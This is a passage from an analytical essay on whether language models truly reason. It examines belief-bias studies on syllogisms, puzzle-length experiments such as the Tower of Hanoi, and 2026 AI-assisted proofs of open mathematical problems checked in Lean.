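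### What evidence could decide

Researchers could test for something close to taking by finding a state in the model that represents some premises as supporting a conclusion, then changing that state while leaving the premises alone. If the model stopped drawing the conclusion, and drew it again once they restored the state, that would be good evidence that it draws conclusions partly because it represents the premises as supporting them. Researchers can also test Brandom's requirements by checking whether a model accepts the consequences of its claims and withdraws claims when it loses its grounds for them. Experiments on conflicts between goals can show which goals a model acts on, but not whether it chose them freely.

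Evidence about models can't settle who is responsible for their reasoning. Boghossian excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible, but we might start to even if the machines stayed the same. If he means that machines don't deserve praise or blame, he needs an argument about control. For animals, he relies on the idea that a responsible thinker could have done otherwise. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this means even for people, and testing language models won't resolve that disagreement.

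Boghossian also suspects that inference may be as hard to explain in terms of natural processes as consciousness. If so, we might not be able to tell whether a network infers, even from a complete description of it. The same might be true of a brain, so someone who shares his suspicion can't treat the lack of visible reasons inside a language model as proof that it has none.

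## Whether answers follow the form of a problem or its familiarity

Anyone who sees that an argument about flying whales is valid should see that an argument of the same form about blargs is valid too. Changing the order of the premises shouldn't affect the answer, nor should needing forty such steps instead of one to reach the conclusion. A system that relies on familiarity will give worse answers as problems become less like those it has encountered before. Researchers have tried to test whether a system relies on form or familiarity by changing a problem's content, wording or length while keeping its logic the same.

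### Changing the content

People often fail this kind of test. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people tended to accept invalid syllogisms when the conclusions were believable, a content effect known as belief bias. In Peter Wason's selection task, volunteers see four cards and have to pick the ones that could disprove a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most choose the wrong cards, but they do much better when a rule of the same form is about something familiar, such as the legal age for drinking beer. The most influential explanation is that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slower, analytical one, and often answer using the fast one.

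In a 2024 paper, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models, both in syllogisms and in the selection task. They showed that plausibility affected the answers but did not explain how. Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside ten newer models with 4 to 32 billion weights.

Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premise types. Each pair appears with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and with both plausible and implausible conclusions. One valid but implausible example is "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats", which follows as long as there are some canines. The models had to say whether each argument was valid, either straight away or after writing a chain of thought. Here is how often two of them were right, in per cent:

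| Syllogisms | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect (0 to 1) | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

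The content effect in the last row is the average of two differences in accuracy (A):

CE = ½ [(A_valid, plausible − A_valid, implausible) + (A_invalid, implausible − A_invalid, plausible)]

For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, this is ½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)], or 0.348. A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference to the model's accuracy, and a score of 1 means that it decides every answer. (The accuracies for the chain-of-thought columns work out at 0.095 and 0.018, slightly different from the published scores.)

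When they answered directly, both models rejected about four in ten of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, like the whale argument. They made far fewer of these errors when they wrote out their steps first, but Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 13 per cent of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, like the one about black dogs.

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how a model represented validity by averaging its internal activity over the syllogisms it labeled valid and subtracting the average over those it labeled invalid. The difference is a direction in the space of the model's activity. They computed a second direction in the same way from single statements that the model labeled true or false. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the validity direction and those for two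 unrelated distinctions, one of them between harmful and harmless requests, was never above 0.13.

The overlap also affects the answers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues pushed a model's activity along the true-or-false direction while it judged a syllogism, they could flip its judgment of validity. Pushing along the validity direction could also flip its judgment of whether a plain statement was true. Both interventions worked only in some of the later layers. Across models and prompts, a greater overlap went with a larger content effect. The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, because most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises.

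They could also shift the activity away from plausibility, which cut the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072 without any written steps. That model's accuracy hardly changed, so it made about as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly. Qwen3-14B became about ten points more accurate under the same treatment. Oddly, writing a chain of thought reduced the content effect but not the overlap, so the written steps seem to compensate for the overlap.

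The validity direction is derived from the model's own verdicts, right or wrong, so it shows where the model represents its verdict and would exist even if the model had guessed. These results are therefore not evidence that the model has a logical rule that something else overrides, a possibility Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allowed for. Evidence of a rule has to come from the steps before the verdict, where other researchers have traced a circuit for syllogisms.

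### Better models and a harder competition

The models in that study are fairly small. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* compared 14 models, some of them much larger, on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on all the syllogisms where logic and intuition agreed and on 99.2 per cent of those where they conflicted. Three other models also had gaps of under two percentage points. At the other end, Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0 and 35.2 per cent, a gap of 46.9 points.

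The large gaps are less informative than they look. The study counted syllogisms made of invented words as having unbelievable conclusions, so 58 of the 78 conflicting cases were valid, compared with only 18 of the 82 agreeing ones. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore get 78 per cent of the agreeing cases right and 26 per cent of the conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected five out of six valid arguments, so most of its apparent belief bias may be a general tendency to answer "invalid". The formula that Bertolazzi and colleagues use avoids this problem because it compares valid arguments only with valid ones and invalid only with invalid. The problem doesn't affect the near-perfect scores, since a tendency to favour one answer could not produce them.

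In early 2026 the content effect was the subject of a competition at SemEval, an annual workshop where research teams build systems for the same language task. The teams' systems had to judge syllogisms in up to 12 languages, sometimes with irrelevant premises mixed in. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

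Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the basic English task. Their system used a language model and some hand-written patterns to extract each argument's form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 that are valid in classical logic. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar system, which rewrites each syllogism in a standard form and uses a fixed program to decide whether it is valid. Both systems ignore content because their designers built the last step to ignore it. Unlike Block's table of conversations, a table of 24 forms can handle arguments on any subject. But the language model only helped to translate the arguments, so it shouldn't be credited with the deduction.

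In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) left more of the judging to language models. Five combinations of model and prompt voted on each of 960 syllogisms, and a logic solver decided the answer when the vote was three to two. The vote alone was right 93.4 per cent of the time, and the solver raised this to 94.3 per cent. Only 8 per cent of votes were that close. The solver overruled the majority in 30 of these, correctly in 19 and wrongly in 11.

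Their results also include an exception to the rule that written steps help. For one model, Llama 4 Maverick, the content effect was 3.8 points when the examples gave only answers and 10.1 points when they included reasoning. SemEval measures the content effect differently from the table above. Half of its measure is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" also counts as a content effect. When Akinfaderin and Diallo let the solver decide every case, the content effect was 26 points, although a solver uses only the logical form of an argument. Plausibility changed the solver's accuracy by only about two points on average. Nearly all the rest of the effect came from the solver rejecting valid arguments that a language model had mistranslated.

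The ranking formula exaggerated small differences as well:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with 99 per cent accuracy and a content effect of one point would score about 58 out of 100. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) warns that, with so few test items, this scoring penalises systems that are accurate and nearly unbiased. So a low rank in this competition is weak evidence of belief bias, though the same team found a large content effect in a small model, Qwen 3 4B.

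Prior beliefs still affect some recent models' reasoning outside deduction. *DERELAB* (2026) tested defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a previously reasonable conclusion. For example, someone who concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird should drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The study found significant confirmation bias, a tendency to stick with the earlier belief, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, including for GPT-5.1. GPT-5-mini correctly identified that the new information weakened the conclusion in 95 per cent of cases, but gave the correct revised answer in only 20 per cent. This mismatch is hard to explain by a single underlying belief, because one part of the answer took account of the evidence and the other ignored it. The bias was weaker in Qwen3-32B when it could reason at length before answering.

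### Whether a shared bias means a shared way of thinking

Because people also prefer plausible conclusions, some readers take the content effect as a sign that models reason much as we do. Another similarity is that models make fewer errors when they write out their steps, much as people do when they slow down.

Models and people can make the same mistake for different reasons. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes three possible sources of the biases that models share with people. Models may pick them up from text that reflects human errors. Some, such as giving too much weight to what comes early in a prompt, may come from the network's design, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Training on human preferences may add more, because the people who rate the answers are biased themselves. Picking up biases from text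 or from human ratings does not require a model to have an intuitive system competing with an analytical one.

The shared bias isn't evidence against reasoning in models either. People conclude from the 1983 experiment that humans reason imperfectly, not that they can't reason, and someone who thinks models reason can conclude the same about them. To show that the resemblance is more than superficial, researchers would need to find that models and people make mistakes on the same particular items, and that the same changes help both.

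The best models don't share belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* suggests that they are becoming formal logic engines and reasoning less like people. If belief bias is the mark of humanlike reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash may well reason less like a person than a small model that gets half its syllogisms wrong does, but lacking that bias is an advantage in deduction.

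### Changing the wording

A problem can look like a well-known one but have a different answer. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed. One was addition in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. The models did much worse than in base ten, although the procedure is the same. Tom McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded messages better when the shift was 13 places, which is common on the internet, than when it was a rarer number.

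These results count against the view that GPT-4 had learned addition or shifting in general. But most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine, and this wouldn't show that they had only memorised base ten. They know the general method but have had far less practice using it in base nine. Familiarity can help someone apply a rule they know, or let them answer correctly without knowing it. A more important test is how accuracy changes when there is time to work through each column, as a person with a pencil can then get nearly all such sums right.

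Irrelevant details also led earlier models to wrong answers. If a question about the number of apples in a basket adds that three of them are green, the answer shouldn't change, but a model might subtract the three. Song and colleagues cite studies in which models changed their answers after distracting remarks were added, the same information was reordered or the question was put in equivalent words. They report the same of tests about other people's beliefs, such as one where the model has to say what somebody would expect to find in a closed container with the wrong label. GPT-4 struggled with such tests, and its scores dropped sharply after small changes to the phrasing. Newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many of the standard versions but could still fail when a detail changed.

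Most of the studies in that survey date from 2023 to 2025, so they are poor evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. On short deductions, the best models from 2025 already coped with rewording. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* presented each argument in four versions: as written, with invented words, with the premises swapped, and with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions for 99 per cent of the arguments, DeepSeek V3.1 for 89 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B for only 52 per cent. A consistent model is not necessarily accurate, since Llama 3.2 3B reached 75 per cent mainly by rejecting nearly every argument.

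Ordinary English is harder than those tidy syllogisms. Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver relied on a language model to extract the logical form, and it gave wrong verdicts when the model misread an argument. In one argument, the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but the model took it to mean that none are. In another, it treated "the class of birds" as a category separate from birds. The solver alone was right on 98 per cent of the invalid arguments but only 52 per cent of the valid ones, because a misreading usually makes a valid argument invalid but tends to leave an invalid one invalid.

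When the same models judged the arguments directly, they did better than the solver did with their translations. In one round of testing, every combination of model and prompt scored between 80 and 89 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the solver alone. So the models probably did not judge the arguments using the form that they could write down. They may have represented the form differently, or used several cues at once. Either way, asking a model to state an argument's logic is not a reliable way to find out how it judges the argument.

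Familiar wording can still mislead good models in 2026. Some advised people who wanted to wash their car to walk to a nearby car wash, which would leave the car at home. On syllogisms, though, strong and weak models now differ so much that a claim about how "language models" respond to rewording means little unless the model is named.

### Changing the length

The clearest prediction of Kambhampati's theory of approximate retrieval is about length. If a model has learned a procedure, it should be able to repeat it for as long as it has room to write. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with puzzles that can be made larger without adding rules.

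"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on puzzles because the usual mathematics tests seemed unreliable. People did better on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 competition was easier, but models did worse. One possible reason is that questions from 2024 were in the models' training text.

The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player first moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the work and adds one move, which makes the minimum

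moves = 2ⁿ − 1

In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue counters along a line by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, with ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles of different sizes. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles and wrote less, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although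 they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general methods for planning.

Lawsen (2025) found faults in the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is far harder to find than any other valid solution, though the marking accepted either. Shojaee and colleagues' results for both kinds of puzzle therefore need correcting, and those for the larger River Crossing puzzles are invalid.

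Lawsen attributes the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens a move, a budget of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc puzzle but not for the 8,191 of a 13-disc one. But most models collapsed before they reached nine discs, where a full answer needs only about 5,000 tokens, so the limit itself can't explain those failures. Lawsen argues that the models cut their answers short, and quotes an output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This probably accounts for some failures, but stopping early and making an illegal move need different explanations, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

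Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and nearly all the programs worked. He ran only a few trials. More importantly, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the program must appear many times in the training text, and a model could write it from memory. The experiment shows that models can state the method, which isn't in dispute. Not knowing the method doesn't explain their failures on the puzzle, since they also failed when the prompt contained it.

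### How small errors add up

A long puzzle can also defeat a system that knows the method perfectly well but sometimes slips. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability p, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that it never repairs one. The chance of a perfect solution for n discs is then

P = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right will complete the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, 36 per cent of the time.

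| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A system that gets 99 moves in 100 right would thus solve most five-disc puzzles but almost none with nine discs. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although only the number of moves has changed. The calculation also explains why including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips. A modest gain in reliability can likewise look like a breakthrough, because cutting the error rate from one in a thousand moves to one in ten thousand raises the success rate at ten discs from 36 to 90 per cent.

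The calculation doesn't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. If slips were the only cause of failure, the models should have had less trouble with puzzles that need fewer moves. But as Lawsen points out, a model may make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and then struggle with a much shorter planning problem. He thinks this is because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to choose, whereas Blocks World requires searching through many possible moves. The calculation also doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

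The assumption that mistakes are never repaired is also the most revealing. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model, without extended thinking. Its first 22 moves were correct, but on the 23rd it put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It carried on to move 63, where it reported that all the discs had arrived. Seven discs need at least 127 moves, while six can be moved in 63. A person who knew the rules might well make the same slip, but would be likely to notice a large disc sitting on a small one. Someone who understands a procedure can usually check it as well as carry it out, and this model didn't check.

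Kambhampati's inference horizon is a rival explanation, and in principle the two are easy to tell apart. If a model only slips occasionally, its moves should be as reliable at the 900th step as at the 50th, whereas if it has an inference horizon, they should get worse once the solution grows longer than those in its training. *LEAD* (2026) helps test this by giving the model the best strategy and asking for both the next move and the resulting position, which separates choosing the wrong move from losing track of the discs. In one version the model works through the whole puzzle in a single context, and in another it sees only the current position and makes one move. A model that does well one move at a time but badly over a long run can apply the strategy but has trouble keeping track of a growing record.

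Bubeck's statement that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem Apple reported fits either explanation, since a lower error rate and a longer horizon would each move the collapse to harder puzzles. He gave Quanta Magazine no figures, and said it "would be interesting to revisit those results". *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 2025, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine families of puzzle, but its results can't establish how GPT-5.5 would perform. Bubeck's statement is plausible, because a model could hardly have found a long proof like the one for the unit distance problem if it made an error every hundred steps and never corrected it. A proper retest would still be useful, and should report the accuracy of each move as well as the share of puzzles solved.

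Few people could work out 1,023 moves in their heads without an error either. Again, a shared weakness is little evidence of a shared method. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want AI systems to carry out algorithms dependably, whether or not this counts as reasoning. Ordinary software can solve a 20-disc puzzle without a mistake, and nobody thinks it is more rational than a person.

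### The "mirage" experiment

People outside the company cannot tell how familiar a problem is to a commercial model, because the training text is secret. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this limitation by training their own models from scratch at Arizona State University. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and their training data contained only puzzles about letters.

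The two main operations were shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns it into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string as a chain of thought before the answer.

The models were right every time on combinations they had been trained on. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible combinations (shift then shift, shift then move, and move then shift) and tested them on the fourth, move then move. These models got only 0.01 per cent of the answers right, although the intermediate steps they wrote were correct. Models trained on a shift and a move in only one order wrote the wrong steps when tested on the other order, but they got every answer right because the order does not affect the result. In both cases,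 the models seem to have fallen back on the nearest pattern from training.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Stray tokens in the question made the models less accurate. The researchers found similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. They concluded that apparent structured reasoning can be a mirage that fades when a problem differs even moderately from the training examples.

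They also offer a mathematical argument, a limit on how badly a model can do on new problems:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the model's expected error on the test problems and R_train its average error on the n training examples. B is the largest error possible on any one problem. Δ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. Because the formula only sets an upper limit on error, it guarantees good performance when Δ is small but doesn't predict bad performance when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, which no model could exceed anyway. The formula would still hold for a model that had learned the rule for combining operations and made no errors even with Δ at 1, so the case for a mirage rests entirely on the experiments.

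The experiments show that a model can write correct-looking steps, and get perfect scores on familiar problems, without having learned to combine the operations in a new way. That is a good reason to distrust high scores when a test resembles the training data. But when Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing combination, amounting to about 0.015 per cent of the data, the models quickly learned to handle it. The researchers take this as more evidence that success depends on similar examples. But the models may equally have learned nearly everything they needed already, and lacked only a few examples showing that the operations could be combined in this way.

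The paper's first version also used an example from a commercial model, a version of Gemini. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, the model correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* tried the question in 2025 on GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both got it right. One question proves little either way, but it shows how quickly such examples go out of date.

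It is much less clear whether findings from small models trained only on letter puzzles apply to large ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that their puzzles leave out much of the richness of natural language, and that nobody can measure how far a question lies from the training text of a commercial model. The variety of a model's training may matter more than its size. Lake and Baroni's transformer, which handled new languages well, had been trained on a great many, while the letter models had seen just three combinations of two operations. Those three examples gave no indication that operations can be combined freely. People would find the fourth combination easy, but only after years of following all kinds of instructions, nearly all of which put familiar steps in a new order.

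## What AI proofs of open mathematical problems show

Companies keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has already seen the answer to a problem. If the problem was unsolved, the model can't have been trained on a proof, because none existed. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* cites a count by which a single OpenAI release in October covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

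Trying many cases can turn up a counterexample, but it can't prove a general statement. Of three well-known results from the year, the one on the unit distance problem is a counterexample, while those on the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis prove general statements.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n pairs, since nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points. Finer grids do better. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each point is one unit from the points five steps away along its row or column, and also from those three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes 12 neighbours, or about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/65 there are 36 neighbours. The best grids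 of this kind give

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Perhaps most experts agreed, according to Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI had not trained this general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or equipped it to search through proof strategies, and according to Bubeck the model didn't use a proof assistant. Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians, rewrote the proof for human readers. They report that the model produced the mathematics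 "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

The proof treats each point as a complex number, a + bi. Adding a number of magnitude one, such as (3 + 4i)/5, moves a point exactly one unit, so the 12 neighbours in the finer grid correspond to 12 such numbers. The model replaced the grid's number system with a series of more complicated ones, whose degree, f, increases without limit. Roughly, the number of points grows like a^f and the number of neighbours like b^f, for fixed a and b above one. The number of neighbours is then a fixed power of the number of points, which the conjecture ruled out.

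Mathematicians already knew most of the ideas in the proof. Number theorists knew how to build such series of number systems, and others had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to find one suitable number, but the new proof requires a great many. The new idea was to let the degree grow in this problem. Alon and colleagues found part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" and replaced it with something simpler.

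Lean was used only afterwards. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof. This version assumes two older theorems without proving them.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's 6 October release contained 372 groups of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to a problem. One such problem, Max Cut, is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always achieves at least about 88 per cent of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

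According to Mowshowitz, a single model produced all the October results, mostly from a single prompt. It tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. The prompt was to solve each problem even if it was open. So people chose the problems but mostly didn't suggest how to solve them, and the model failed far more often than one would guess from the list of successes.

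The Unique Games proof came with a Lean version, so a computer could check it even though hardly anyone could read the paper. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help and that its citations were often irrelevant, but she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In proofs of this kind, a code is a way to write out a possible solution with so much redundancy that a few random checks will probably expose a bad one. Moshkovitz said that the new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" familiar to specialists.

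These were first impressions from the evening of the release. But she was one of the people best placed to recognise a borrowed construction, and she had hoped to prove the conjecture herself, so she had no reason to exaggerate the machine's achievement.

### How Lean checks a step

Here is a complete proof in Lean, in two lines.

```
example (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q :=
  h p
```

The first line introduces two statements, P and Q, with a premise h that P implies Q and a premise p that P is true. The conclusion, Q, comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof, which applies h to p.

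Lean treats a proof h of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Given a proof p of P, one can write "h p" to apply the function. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, accepts "h p" as a proof of Q because h takes a proof of P and p is one. If someone had a proof q of Q and tried to conclude P by writing "h q", the kernel would reject it, because q is a proof of Q and h takes a proof of P. The kernel applies the same check whether P and Q are about whales or prime numbers, so its computation does not depend on their content.

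Longer proofs combine many such steps and can use any theorem in Mathlib, a shared library that mathematicians wrote in Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that once someone adds a result to the library, everyone can use it, so later proofs become easier to write.

The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended, which is a harder problem. Someone could label a much easier statement "Riemann hypothesis" and prove that instead. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis that mathematicians had written in Mathlib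 well before anyone had a proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It says that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one particular line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note.

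The Lean and Mathlib communities, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the next day after confirming that it proved the right statement and running it through several independent checkers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that within about two weeks people had cut the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

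Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided them to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives one example out of what he says were tens. Sergei Stepanov had earlier proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. His argument depended on multiplicity (counting a root more than once), which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity by chaining operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. The timeline in the note runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result,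 to 16 November.

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he had only Claude for a witness, so this isn't a neutral record. It does claim a substantial part for himself, and outsiders described the partnership similarly. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared it to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a New York Times report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

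| Result | What people contributed to finding it | Role of Lean | Who understood it at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | the problem | others added a version later | nine mathematicians, who had rewritten it |
| Unique Games | the problem and, probably, a standard prompt | released with the paper | apparently nobody |
| Riemann | the general approach | the only complete form of the proof | Alpöge, in part |

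### Proposing steps and checking them

When a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it, it isn't obvious which of them is deducing. Only Lean's steps are guaranteed to be valid. But Lean accepts any valid step, whether or not it is useful, and it did not choose an approach to the Riemann hypothesis or suggest a code for Unique Games.

A checker also can't make up for a proposer that picks steps blindly. Suppose that at each point in a proof there are 20 valid moves, only one of which leads towards the conclusion. A fast computer could search the roughly 10^13 possible sequences of ten steps, but no computer could search the roughly 10^130 sequences of 100 steps. Finding a long proof therefore requires good choices at nearly every step, and in the October results the model made most of them.

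Choosing good proof steps is still different from deducing. A model might propose a hundred steps, 90 of them invalid, and keep the ones Lean accepts. Its suggestions would be useful, but only Lean would guarantee that the conclusion follows. It seems fair to say that such a system as a whole deduces, while the model alone only guesses intelligently. Mathematicians also guess first and check afterwards, but they can do the checking themselves.

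This is why the unit distance proof matters so much, even though the other two results are more famous. If Bubeck is right, no program was rejecting the model's bad steps while it worked, so the model itself must have avoided invalid steps or caught them later in its chain of thought. Even a small rate of uncorrected error would have ruined a long argument, as it does with long puzzles.

OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems and announced a success, so the proof shows that the model can solve such a problem but not how often it does. Mathematicians, rather than Lean, then checked the proof. Readers can't safely trust such proofs until one or the other has checked them. Authors or OpenAI have withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts in the October release, and according to Mowshowitz, none of the three had a Lean version.

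Alpöge's note doesn't make clear what part Lean played in finding the Riemann proof. He writes that he and Claude have "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that they had the arguments first. But no complete version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language was available for comparison.

### Marcus on guidance and generality

People debating these results often conflate three claims: that an argument is valid, that the model found it by reasoning, and that somebody understands it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, mostly disputes what the proofs imply about the models' capabilities. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that current AI couldn't have achieved it without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician.

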